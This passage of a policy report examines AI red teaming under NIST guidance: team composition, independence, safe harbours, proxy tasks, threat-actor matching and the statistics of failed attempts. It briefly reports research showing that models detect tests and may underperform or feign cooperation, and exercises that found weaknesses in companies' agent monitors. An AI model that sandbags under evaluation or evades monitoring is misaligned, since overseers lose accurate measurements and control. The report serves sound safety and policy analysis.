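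These were simulations, and people may respond differently. Still, if two teams differ in both members and instructions, a developer cannot tell which caused the difference in their results. A company that recruits a varied team and then tells everyone to look for one narrow harm may also lose much of the benefit of that variety.

Whether the extra failures matter depends on what the system is for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that treating red teaming as a contest with an adversary often sidelines harms such as reinforcing racial stereotypes or marginalising dialects. One biased remark may do little damage, but a system that screens job applicants could repeat the same bias thousands of times. The lab assistant's supplier has good reason to recruit people who would notice the bias if customers use the system for hiring, but the money is better spent on another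 chemist if customers use it only to order chemicals.

The evidence is strongest for having members of affected groups judge the answers, even if other people or programs write the attacks.

### People and automated attackers

Most published red-teaming methods are now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 were manual.

Programs are good at trying attacks repeatedly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges on Crucible, a platform for practising attacks on AI. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled, so automation probably accounts for only part of the gap. The paper recommends having people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

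*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people also tend to miss odd-looking inputs that work very well, and that the most capable attacking models already matched experienced human red-teamers. When Feffer, Qian and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a frontier model, the frontier model succeeded more often against the same targets.

But a count of successful attacks is only as accurate as the judgement of which outputs are harmful. Kim and colleagues cite research in which human red teams were better at uncovering context-dependent stereotypes and culturally specific biases. A program can prompt the lab assistant to rate ten thousand CVs and may still fail to flag a polite remark about someone's university as an insult.

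A model that plays different people is a cheap substitute for a varied team. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), giving an automated attacker personas raised its success rate. Personas may well produce attacks nobody would otherwise have tried. But a persona is only what a model has learned about a kind of person, and that could include the stereotypes the red team is looking for.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should make human testers more proficient and leave them in control of their work. This fits NIST's view, which later evidence largely supports, that people and AI may be suited to finding different harms.

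### Cost, tokenism and distress

Human testers are expensive, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that this limits the number and diversity of test cases. Fees may be the smaller part of the expense. Kim and colleagues paid 20 participants $38 each, or $760 in total, but they also had to screen volunteers from a pool of 117 and work with a counselling psychologist. A small supplier could automate most of the attacks and pay a few well-chosen people to review the results.

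Tokenism is harder to fix with money. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It found that such events let the public evaluate systems companies have already built but not directly shape those still in development. Singh and colleagues also ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. If the company alone decides, testers may report a harm for which its forms have no category.

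Singh and colleagues accept that people who attend public events can learn how AI systems fail, but they want the public involved earlier and in more ways. The Profile partly supports this. MP-3.4-006 recommends including users in prototyping as well as testing, and Appendix A notes that focus groups and surveys are more common early in development. A supplier could answer the charge of tokenism better by asking technicians what worried them before it built the ordering system than by inviting them to attack the finished product.

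Red teaming can also harm testers. In the Korean study, participants' distress rose sharply during the session (Cohen's d, which measures the size of a change, was about 1.1, and 0.8 counts as large). They also became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the team had excluded seven applicants at higher risk, monitored everyone for distress, and provided a meditation break and a debriefing.

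Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and the researchers found that taking part had strengthened participants' sense of agency. Nobody reported sustained distress. These results support protecting testers and letting them decide for themselves more than they support keeping affected people off red teams.

NIST partly addresses how to protect red-teamers. Appendix A recommends informed consent and pay, and MS-2.2-003 recommends letting people withdraw. MS-2.6-001 calls for assessing the wellbeing of anyone exposed to violent, offensive or sexually explicit material during a system's "training and maintenance", but does not name red-teamers. *Reality Check* also recommends putting psychological safeguards in place before anyone enrols. Practice 4.2 of the second draft suggests protecting testers from legal liability but does not mention distress. This is a serious omission because the guidance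 also covers sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

Even when a red team automates the writing of attacks, someone usually has to read at least some of the model's answers. While checking the output of their simulated attacks, Feffer, Qian and colleagues came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

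## How independent the red team should be

Even a red team with the right mix of people may have reasons to test a model less rigorously than it should. Suppose a chemist testing the lab assistant works for the developer, helped to train the model and will get a bonus if it is released on time. She may know its weaknesses better than anyone, but customers would be right to question her report if she found nothing wrong.

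"Independent" can mean at least four things about a tester:

- She did not build the model.
- She does not work for the developer.
- Her pay does not depend on a result the developer would like.
- She can publish what she finds without the developer's permission.

An employee in the developer's security department may not have helped build the model, but she works for the same company as the people who did. A consultancy is outside the company, but it may want another contract and may not be allowed to publish under its current one. A university researcher who pays for her own account may meet all four conditions, but she sees only what any customer sees, and the developer could close her account for trying to get around its safeguards.

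NIST's documents cover some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | The Profile | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not build the model | Recommended | Covered by the advice to use outside experts | Part of one factor to consider |
| Does not work for the developer | One option among several | Recommended | Part of one factor to consider |
| No pay that rewards a good result for the developer | Only a mention of "funding bias" | Recommended | A factor to consider |
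| Free to publish | No recommendation | Left to the developer's disclosure policy | Left to the developer's disclosure policy |

### Independence in the Profile

The Profile's most specific rule on independence, MS-1.3-003, calls for keeping a model's developers out of feedback exercises on that model. An internal team can meet this requirement, because the rule excludes only people "directly involved" in developing the same model. Someone who built last year's version could take part, and so could a manager who has promised customers a release date.

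In GV-3.2-001, NIST recommends policies that strengthen oversight through independent evaluations, whose type and robustness should be proportionate to the risks. If the lab assistant only answers questions about stock levels, a colleague from another team might be independent enough. If the underlying model might help someone grow a pathogen, the developer would need outside specialists. This is sensible, but the organisation itself identifies the risks that set the level of scrutiny, so a developer that overlooks a danger will probably also arrange too little independent testing to discover it.

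Two other actions under Govern mention outsiders. GV-4.1-002 calls for policies on measuring risk through exercises "such as AI red-teaming or independent external evaluations". The "or" lets an organisation choose a red team of its own staff, and the action does not mention proportion to risk. GV-1.2-002 is firmer because it calls for both internal and external evaluations, starting before release and continuing afterwards, of a system's risky capabilities and how well its safety measures hold up. It is the Profile's clearest request for outside testing, although it does not specify red teaming or rule out conflicts of interest.

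The Profile has little on pay. MP-1.1-003 lists funding bias, along with confirmation bias and groupthink, among the things a plan for measuring risk may need to address. GV-2.1-005, which recommends protecting whistleblowers, might give some help to an internal tester whose managers ignore her findings. But if nobody has broken the law, that protection is for people reporting a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety, or harm that has already happened. A tester with a worrying but preliminary result might not qualify.

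### What changed between the drafts

In recommendation 4.2.3 of the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute went further and told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer" and had no incentives that conflicted with their goal. The draft did not define "meaningfully", so it was unclear whether a former employee who still owned shares in the company would qualify, or a consultancy that got most of its income from one developer.

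In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute omits that recommendation and treats independence and the lack of conflicting incentives only as factors to consider alongside expertise.

A developer could therefore follow the second draft with a red team made up entirely of its own employees, including people who designed the safeguards under attack or whose bonuses depended on the launch date. It would only have to consider independence and decide that expertise mattered more. Both drafts are voluntary, so the developer could have used the same team in 2024, but anyone comparing its records with the guidance could then have seen that it had departed from a plain recommendation.

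Both drafts have developers document the "composition" of the red team, but that doesn't necessarily cover who employed the testers, so the records might not show it. The second draft usefully adds the red team's own feedback on how it interprets the outcome. A team that thought the developer was reading too much into a good result could say so there.

US AISI made a similar edit to Objective 1. The first draft suggested consulting "external experts" to find gaps in the list of threats. It also suggested keeping a description of the internal and external experts who took part. The second draft suggests involving "experts", without specifying where they should come from, and drops the suggestion to keep a description of them.

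A new section on the supply chain in the second draft says that outside evaluators can complement the developer's own work, help keep developers accountable and help define standards for audits. It also suggests that government agencies foster a healthy supply of these evaluators. Recommendation 4.2.3 would have told developers to let outside evaluators test a model before release, but nothing in the new section does.

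NIST gave no reason for the change in its announcement of the second draft, which does not mention the independence of red teams.

### The case for outside testers

Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its own model. Their *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US non-profit, adds that outsiders may bring expertise or perspectives the developer lacks, and so find problems it would have missed.

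In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, argued that decisions about training and releasing powerful models affect too many people to leave to developers alone. They expect outside scrutiny to give developers an incentive to test thoroughly and act on the results. They would extend that scrutiny to the company's decision-making and to applications built on the model, including the lab assistant.

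Internal teams may also share the developer's assumptions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a criticism that in-house red teams are not "sufficiently blinded", meaning that they know too much about what the developer expects, and that they use the developer's categories of harm rather than ones users might suggest. An engineer who knows that the lab assistant blocks questions about nerve agents may spend a week attacking that block and never try a question that a technician unaware of it might ask, such as how to dispose of an unlabelled bottle, even though the answer could injure the technician.

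Scholars writing through Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy told NIST that independent third parties are best placed to evaluate AI agents. They still saw an important role for developers in releasing standard tools and tests for measuring misuse risk.

Most of this is reasoning about incentives. A trial in which inside and outside teams of similar skill attacked the same model would make it more convincing.

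### The case for internal testers

An internal team can start as soon as there is something to test. The second draft advises developers to evaluate a model's capabilities during training, after training and again inside a product. An outside team might need a new contract and new accounts each time, and the developer might have replaced the tested version by the time the team reported.

Another advantage is secrecy, because an unreleased model is valuable and every additional person with access to it could leak it. For models that pose severe enough risks, US AISI suggests that developers consider restricting and monitoring access even for the people who build and evaluate them. A red team's results can also be dangerous if they include a working method for getting weapons advice.

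But a developer may have no weapons experts on its staff. For these subjects, Ee and colleagues recommend that developers partner with organisations that have the expertise, such as government agencies, or offer higher pay to attract experts. CAISI, the successor to US AISI, has since tested models as an outside organisation of this kind.

Employees also usually have deeper access to a model and more computing power to attack it with, though this advantage is partly the developer's choice. Ee and colleagues point out that companies limit how fast outside customers can send requests but can lift those limits for a red team they trust. They also suggest research interfaces that would let outsiders do more than ordinary customers can, without letting them copy the model.

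Speed is the hardest of the three arguments to answer. It supports using employees for constant testing while a model is changing, but it is a much weaker reason to have them do the final test before release. Schuett and colleagues recommended that red teams include people from both inside and outside the organisation, which would let a developer keep the speed of its own staff without being the only judge of its work.

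### How to keep outside testers independent

A developer that hires an outside red team can still control the exercise. It could choose a friendly firm, forbid the firm to test the ordering system, and publish only the favorable findings.

In its response to NIST, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described degrees of outside involvement in red teaming. At the highest degree, an independent organisation designs, directs, carries out and oversees the whole exercise, and the developer only provides access. Stating the degree is more useful than calling a red team "external", because an outside expert who follows the developer's script has much less freedom than one who chooses the targets.

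Ee and colleagues also wanted outsiders to have the authority to decide the methods and scope of their tests. They asked NIST to write standards on how developers select and pay testers, what access they give them, which results are reported and to whom. They drew on research into auditing in other industries, where auditors can lose independence if their firm sells the client other services or has worked for the client too long. Ideally, they wrote, a separate body would set and enforce conflict-of-interest rules for testers.

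They wanted developers to supply outside testers with money, time and computing power, but acknowledged in a footnote that testers who depend on a developer for these things are less independent of it. They suggested that governments provide some of the funding or computing power. Without public money, a developer could at least pay a fixed fee in advance, so that testers would not lose money if they found something embarrassing.

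GovAI's researchers also asked for standards. Schuett and colleagues listed independence as one of six conditions for effective outside scrutiny, along with access, resources, expertise, proportionality to the risks and a "searching attitude". They warned that measures suited to the most dangerous models could be excessive for others, and suggested using the computing power used in training as a rough guide to a model's impact. *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024), from a larger GovAI group, suggested that developers explain how outsiders, including the public, help assess their models' risks, so that readers could judge how far to trust a company's statements.

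NIST did not write the standards these groups wanted. The Profile calls for independent evaluations without defining them, and the second misuse-risk draft leaves out the test of meaningful independence, which was itself undefined.

### Legal protection for invited testers

A red team does things that a developer normally forbids. If the terms of service ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a tester violates those terms by doing her job. She may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

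Recommendation 4.2.6 covers teams the developer invites. The first draft suggested waiving the terms of service and indemnifying testers for legal liability arising from their interactions with the model. The second draft suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability, and adds that developers should try to minimise "institutional or legal obstacles". The added phrase is broader in one way, since it could cover a company's slow approval process as well as the threat of a lawsuit.

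It may also protect testers less. A developer that waives liability gives up only its own claims against them, while one that indemnifies them agrees to cover their costs if somebody else sues. If a red team tricked the lab assistant into sending a real chemical company twenty false orders, that company could still sue despite the developer's waiver, and only an indemnity would help the testers.

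### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no contract with the developer. Practice 6.4, nearly the same in both drafts, recommends a safe harbour for them, meaning a public promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy. That policy sets out how to report a flaw to the company, how to share it with the public and how the company will respond.

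The developer writes that policy, so it can take back much of the freedom the safe harbour gives. It could require researchers to get permission before publishing and withdraw the safe harbour from anyone who didn't. US AISI does not recommend a deadline after which researchers may publish without permission.

A single disclosure deadline would be hard to set because a published method for breaking a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as customers, and the developer may not be able to fix the flaw quickly. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall their copies. Under Practice 4.2 of the second draft, developers consider how much earlier than the public they will learn of a flaw, and whether they could fix it in that time. But a disclosure policy with no time limit lets a company withhold an embarrassing finding indefinitely.

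US AISI also suggests that developers consider giving vetted outside researchers versions of a model with fewer safeguards. This could allow much better research, but the company does the vetting and may favor researchers who have treated it favorably. Both drafts recommend documenting the process for granting this access, so rejected applicants could at least cite that process when they object.

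In the second draft, Practice 6.4 is meant to encourage research on misuse risk only, so a developer could follow it and still threaten a researcher who showed that the lab assistant rated CVs unfairly. The Profile covers that kind of bias but is less specific about protecting the people who look for it.

In comments to NIST in early 2024, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, also emphasised the distinction between security and non-security testing, according to Mitchell (2024) in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*. The council, many of whose members test or red-team AI systems themselves, told NIST that testing should be only one part of a programme that also includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. In its own summary of the letter, the council takes no position on whether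 red teams should come from outside the developer. It campaigns for outside researchers more generally, and its *What We Do* page lists a more favourable legal environment for AI red teaming and bug bounties among its goals.

### Bounties

A bounty is a payment for finding and reporting a flaw. Software companies have long used them, and Practice 6.5 recommends them for flaws that could lead to misuse of a model. Researchers must report what they find under the disclosure policy from Practice 6.4, and developers should document the bounty's terms and how to report a flaw.

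Pay that depends on the result is not always a problem. Bounties, for example, pay researchers for breaking the safeguards, which gives them an incentive to find flaws. Both drafts also suggest giving red teams incentives to achieve their goals. The danger is in paying people more, or hiring them again, when they find nothing. With bounties, though, researchers may go after whatever pays best for the least work, and the developer usually decides which submissions deserve a reward.

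RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* argued that developers needed more specific recommendations on bounties than the first draft gave. The second draft adds only a suggestion to look at the norms and best practices of existing programmes, such as those of software vendors. It does not discuss how much to pay, or whether a method that works one time in fifty should count as a flaw.

Safe harbours and bounties fall under Objective 6, on monitoring and responding to misuse. They mostly help people who test a model after its release, so they cannot make up for the weaker advice on using independent red teams before release.

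### Protection in 2026

No common rule requires the leading developers to protect outside researchers in the same way. The main attempt at a shared standard comes from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other businesses. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a framework, launched on 20 January 2026, for authorising good-faith tests of AI systems and legally protecting the testers. HackerOne created it because it thought legal ambiguity could slow responsible research, which suggests that existing policies still left some researchers unsure of their legal position.

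Companies can use the framework to offer researchers protection, but a researcher still has to check whether a model's developer has adopted it or published its own promise. She would also want to know whether the promise covers attempts to get around the model's refusals as well as conventional security bugs, and when she may publish her findings.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it may not cover tests that have little to do with security, such as checking whether a model rates CVs with bias. HackerOne's framework also covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour.

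Copyright law is a further complication because it restricts breaking the digital locks on software. The exemptions for good-faith security research need renewing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, listed four petitions to renew them that were before the US Copyright Office in September.

A 2026 executive order on AI has made researchers' position less certain. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who illegally use AI to access or damage computer systems. In *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, HackerOne wrote that it would matter whether the guidance for prosecutors included clear safe harbours for legitimate research.

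## When a red team's failure counts as evidence of safety

Suppose the developer finds a skilled and independent red team, promises not to sue it, and asks it to get forbidden instructions out of the lab assistant. A month later the team reports that it failed. This doesn't prove that a criminal would fail too, because the team may have run out of time or attempted something harder than a criminal would need to do.

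In the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute spelled out when the conclusion is justified. A developer who wants to say that a threat actor is unlikely to be able to misuse a model should verify that "an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model". In the second draft, the institute only asks developers to find out whether such a team can misuse the model, and leaves the conclusion unstated. But most of the other recommendations in Practice 4.2 make sense only as support for the same argument:

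1. The red team tried to misuse the model and failed.
2. The team was at least as capable as the threat actor.
3. The team's task was at least as easy as the threat actor's.
4. So the threat actor would probably fail too.

| Premise | Support in Practice 4.2, second draft | How it could be false for the lab assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The team really tried | A defined task, a measure of success, incentives and accountability (4.2.3) | The testers get the same fee whether they work for a day or a month |
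| The team was capable enough | Skill (4.2.2), expertise, time and resources (4.2.4), information (4.2.5), access (4.2.7) | The testers have a week and the criminal has a year |
| The task was easy enough | A proxy task no harder than the real outcome (4.2.1) | The model knows nothing about the substitute procedure |

The conclusion needs the word "probably" because a good team can be unlucky. The weaker the developer's support for each premise, the more tentative the conclusion should be.

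### Choosing a proxy task

A red team can rarely attempt the real harmful act, so it attempts a proxy task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to make sure the proxy is at least as easy as causing the harmful outcome, counting both the complexity of the task and the difficulty that the safeguards add.

A red team may fail at a proxy task even though a criminal could succeed at the real one. Suppose the team has to extract instructions for a harmless procedure that the developer has told the model to treat as forbidden. The model may know so little about the procedure that the team would fail even without safeguards. Or the developer may have tuned a filter to that procedure, so that the filter blocks requests for it more reliably than it blocks questions about weapons.

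Choosing a proxy that is easier than the real task is a less serious error than choosing one that is harder. If the team fails even at the easier task, the argument for safety is stronger. If it succeeds, the developer has found a weakness but does not yet know whether a criminal could complete the whole attack.

Appendix C of the second draft sets out five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse it stands for. The institute wrote them for capability evaluations, but they are just as useful for choosing a red team's task:

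- The test can be nearly the same as the misuse, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system.
- It can be a safe substitute that needs the same skills.
- It can be one step of the misuse.
- It can be a different task that experts think needs similar skills.
- It can be a task that experts are confident is much simpler.

How strongly a failure suggests safety depends on the test. A model that cannot complete one necessary step is unlikely to complete the whole task, so a poor result on a single step can be strong evidence of safety. When a test is only distantly related to the misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute would use the result only where a large error is acceptable. It finds that much simpler tasks are often of little use in chemistry and biology, because the best models already match human experts on them.

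### Matching the threat actor

Nobody can check whether a red team is "at least as capable" as the threat actor until the developer names that actor. Appendix D (chemical and biological misuse) and Appendix E (cyber misuse) of the second draft suggest categories of threat actors.

For chemical and biological misuse, the institute separates states, which often have many scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It describes three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. Developers can compare these actors by their scientific experience, available time, access to materials and skill with AI models, including their ability to get around safeguards.

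Cyber attackers are harder to sort because there are so many of them. Defenders usually distinguish hackers associated with governments from criminals who want money, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests dividing both groups further by sophistication and motive. It also mentions sellers of hacking tools, politically motivated "hacktivists" and individuals who just want to do damage.

A failed attack is evidence only about attackers no stronger than the red team. If two chemists fail after a week, the developer has some reason to think that a lone beginner would fail in the same time. It has much less reason to think that an organised group with a year to work would fail, and almost no reason to think that a state would. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and suggests that government agencies supply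 threat profiles for chemical and biological testing.

Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024), asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation" as a way to find risks of catastrophic misuse. In these exercises, the red team realistically imitates attackers who are well resourced, persistent and highly motivated. If such a team failed, that would be evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. But these simulations would cost far more than most exercises, which is a good reason to keep them for the worst harms.

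Time is the resource most likely to fall short. Appendix D says that uplift studies of malicious use, in which people attempt a task with a model's help, should give participants as much time as a threat actor would have. If researchers have to fit a project of several weeks into a few hours, they should shrink the task or allow proportionally more time. Red teams could sensibly follow the same rule. The appendix also recommends looking closely at participants who do unusually well, since they may represent a serious risk even when the average improvement is small. Similarly, one red team member's success matters more than the failures of the rest.

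Under recommendation 4.2.5, the red team should also know at least as much about the model or product as an attacker could find out, and the developer should state explicitly what it has not told the team about how the safeguards work. If a team fails against a filter it didn't know about, its failure shows only that the filter works while it is secret. An attacker might learn about the filter from a former employee or through a few hundred careful experiments.

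### Compensating for a weaker team

Few developers can pay a team to attack one model for a year. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests compensating for the shorter time by giving the team more resources, more access to the model or an easier task. The developer of the lab assistant might switch off one of its two filters, or show the testers the suspicion score the remaining filter gives each message. If the testers still fail, it is more plausible that a patient attacker without these advantages would also fail.

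Nobody knows how much red-teaming time extra access can replace. A week with one filter off could be worth a month of ordinary attempts, or a year, or less than a week if that filter never stopped anyone. A developer could get a rough idea by giving one team extra access and a similar team extra time, and seeing which gets further. Without some such comparison, a developer who says that additional access made up for limited time is guessing.

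Suppose a misuse requires five separate answers from the model. A red team with five days could spend them all on the complete task, or split the task and spend one day on each answer, starting afresh each time. If a team that splits the task cannot get one of the answers, an attacker probably can't complete the misuse unless that answer is available elsewhere. If the team gets all five, the developer still doesn't know whether a beginner could have asked the right questions in the right order and combined the answers.

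Either kind of help therefore makes a red team's failure more informative and its success less informative. A team that succeeds with help should try again without it before anyone decides how serious the weakness is.

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also told developers to account explicitly for any gaps between the red team and the threat actor when interpreting the result. The second draft keeps that instruction for capability evaluations but not for red teaming, where it tells developers to give the team adequate resources as far as possible and to consider compensating for any remaining gaps. This change weakens the guidance, because compensation is seldom complete. Developers should still report the gaps they couldn't close, such as testers having a month when the attackers they worry about have longer.

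### The lowest level of access that works

Attackers have different levels of access to a model. Some can only type into a finished product. Others send requests through an API, a connection that lets software use the model directly, and some APIs let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. Attackers with the most access have the code and the weights. Under Recommendation 4.2.7, developers should consider each level of access a threat actor might have and find the lowest one, if any, at which the red team reaches its goal.

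Knowing what level of access the red team needed to succeed is much more useful than knowing only whether it succeeded. Suppose the team fails through the lab assistant and the ordinary API but succeeds once it can fine-tune the model. The developer then has some evidence for offering the ordinary API and good evidence against offering fine-tuning to everyone. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that fine-tuning through an API can significantly limit a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks. If the team succeeds only with the weights, the safety of the release depends on preventing their theft, so the developer has to examine its computer security as well as its filters.

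A red team that fails even with access to the weights has covered every lower level of access, but only for the model itself. The supplier still needs to test the lab assistant with its file search and ordering system.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Even when every premise holds, repeated failures do not rule out a small chance of success. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

A red team makes 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer and fails every time. Assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown probability of success, *p*. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5% and solve:

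(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a red team fails 300 times in a row, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a good approximation of this bound.

Even if each attempt has only a one per cent chance of success, an attacker can succeed by making more attempts than the red team did. An attacker who tries 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

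The true rate could be well below the bound, or zero. But even much lower rates can leave an attacker with good odds:

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that a team fails 300 times in a row | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

The middle row is the worrying one because three in four teams would report finding nothing, yet nearly two in three attackers would get through. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the team would need about 58,400 failed attempts and no successes.

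A thousand attempts is a realistic number for someone who automates them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analysed about 7,000 attempts per challenge on the Crucible platform, counted across all users.

Real attacks break these assumptions, though not always in the attacker's favour. Attempts are rarely independent. If the team's 300 attempts are small variations on three ideas, they are closer to three attempts than to 300, and the true bound is much looser than 1%. The success rate also changes as people learn. An attacker on the 900th attempt knows what happened on the previous 899, and may know about a weakness published after the red team finished testing.

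But an attacker may never get 1,000 attempts, because a developer that monitors its service could close the account after ten. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes in its appendix on cyber misuse that some uses of a model allow many tries, such as testing an attack on one's own computer, while others require the model to be right each time, such as using that attack on a closely watched target. One forbidden answer may also be of little use by itself. However, needing several answers protects people less than multiplying the probabilities would suggest, because an attacker can keep the first answer while trying for the second.

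The calculation also assumes that the team can recognise success and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a tester who doesn't know chemistry marks a correct and dangerous answer as harmless, the developer will count a success as a failure. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which leading models could reliably tell tests from real use. Some also reasoned about how to respond strategically, which could mean underperforming or appearing more cooperative than they are. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, more red-team attempts will not correct the error, because each attempt is also a test.

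A developer should therefore not report "less than 1%" as the measured risk of misuse. The calculation is more useful as a check on overconfidence, because it shows how little 300 attempts without a success can rule out, even under generous assumptions.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A team can also fail because the model was unable to do what the team asked, or seemed to be, in which case the failure is not evidence that the safeguards work. Testing with the safeguards both on and off distinguishes this kind of failure from one the safeguards caused. If the team fails both ways, the developer is relying on the model being unable to do the task.

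If a model really doesn't know how to cause harm, that is a good reason to think it safe. But a model can look less capable than it is when evaluators do weak "elicitation", their term for drawing out what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both without and with safeguards, but cautions that the test without safeguards can only approximate the worst case, because evaluators can't be certain they have elicited every capability.

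In a letter of 8 September 2024 commenting on the first draft, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested that the U.S. AI Safety Institute expand its guidance on elicitation and on making safeguards robust. METR (2024) had published its own evaluation protocol that March, which includes advice on estimating a model's abilities when testers may have missed some and a list of checks on whether the results are meaningful.

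The two subjects in the letter are connected because poor elicitation may lead a developer to decide that a model needs few safeguards and then give the red team an easy assignment. The mistake could also spread beyond voluntary guidance. In October 2024, METR (2024) told the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency then preparing mandatory reporting rules for developers, that those rules should refer to NIST AI 800-1.

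The second draft sets a stricter standard for elicitation than the first. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for AI systems "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". In 2025 it told evaluators to maximise performance and to account for any additional effort a threat actor could make.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) approached the same problem through "available affordances", meaning the tools and other resources a model can use. A model that can only write text may fail at a task it completes easily with a web browser and a place to run code. In its comments on the first draft, IAPS recommended assessing a model's abilities both on their own and with components such as tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). It also wanted the guidance to recommend more ways to use red teams before release.

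A red team's failure can stop being informative when the model gains new tools. The lab assistant might fail at a forbidden task today because it cannot read a certain kind of data file. If the supplier adds a file reader next month, the safeguards will be the same, but the old result will no longer be evidence of safety. In the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute partly addresses this problem. It notes that users may find better tools after a release and suggests forecasting how much performance could improve as a result. It cites joint pilot studies with its British counterpart in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use biology software.

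People disagree about how far such measurements can be trusted. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, worries that capability evaluation "isn't mature enough" for the role governments expect it to play. It wants harder tests that can show when a serious risk is present as well as when it is absent. This matters for Practice 4.2 because a developer whose tests can only rule danger out will have no measurement of how dangerous a model is once the model succeeds at them.

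### What happens when testers get more time

Two exercises in 2026 suggest that skilled testers can find weaknesses in a few weeks that a company has missed. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI from a three-week exercise by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

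These systems watch for misbehaviour by a company's own agents, so the exercises did not test whether an outsider could get weapons advice from a chatbot. They also did not show how many vulnerabilities the testers would have found in one week or ten. But one or two people are a small team by the standards of a government or a criminal group, and both companies have far more staff and computing power than their testers did. If a shorter exercise finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a system would withstand an attacker who has three weeks.

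The evidence on safeguards against misuse is similar but less precise. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* cites five studies from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that jailbreaks keep succeeding across different models as both attacks and defences develop. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. It also advises that laboratory studies leave time for several attempts at each task, because participants typically improve a great deal after their first failures.

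None of this shows that every safeguard would fail if testers kept going. Some attackers will give up, and a safeguard that takes three weeks of expert work to defeat is much better than one that takes ten minutes. Developers would learn more from a record of when testers found each weakness than from a single verdict at the end. If a team finds four weaknesses in the first week, one in the second and none in the third, further testing may be yielding less. The team stopped too early if it was still finding weaknesses at the same rate on the last day.

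In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to define the period over which red-team results were meant to apply, and to assume that a threat actor would have any information on getting around safeguards that became public in that period. The institute dropped the stated period from the second draft but still told developers to consider what may become public.

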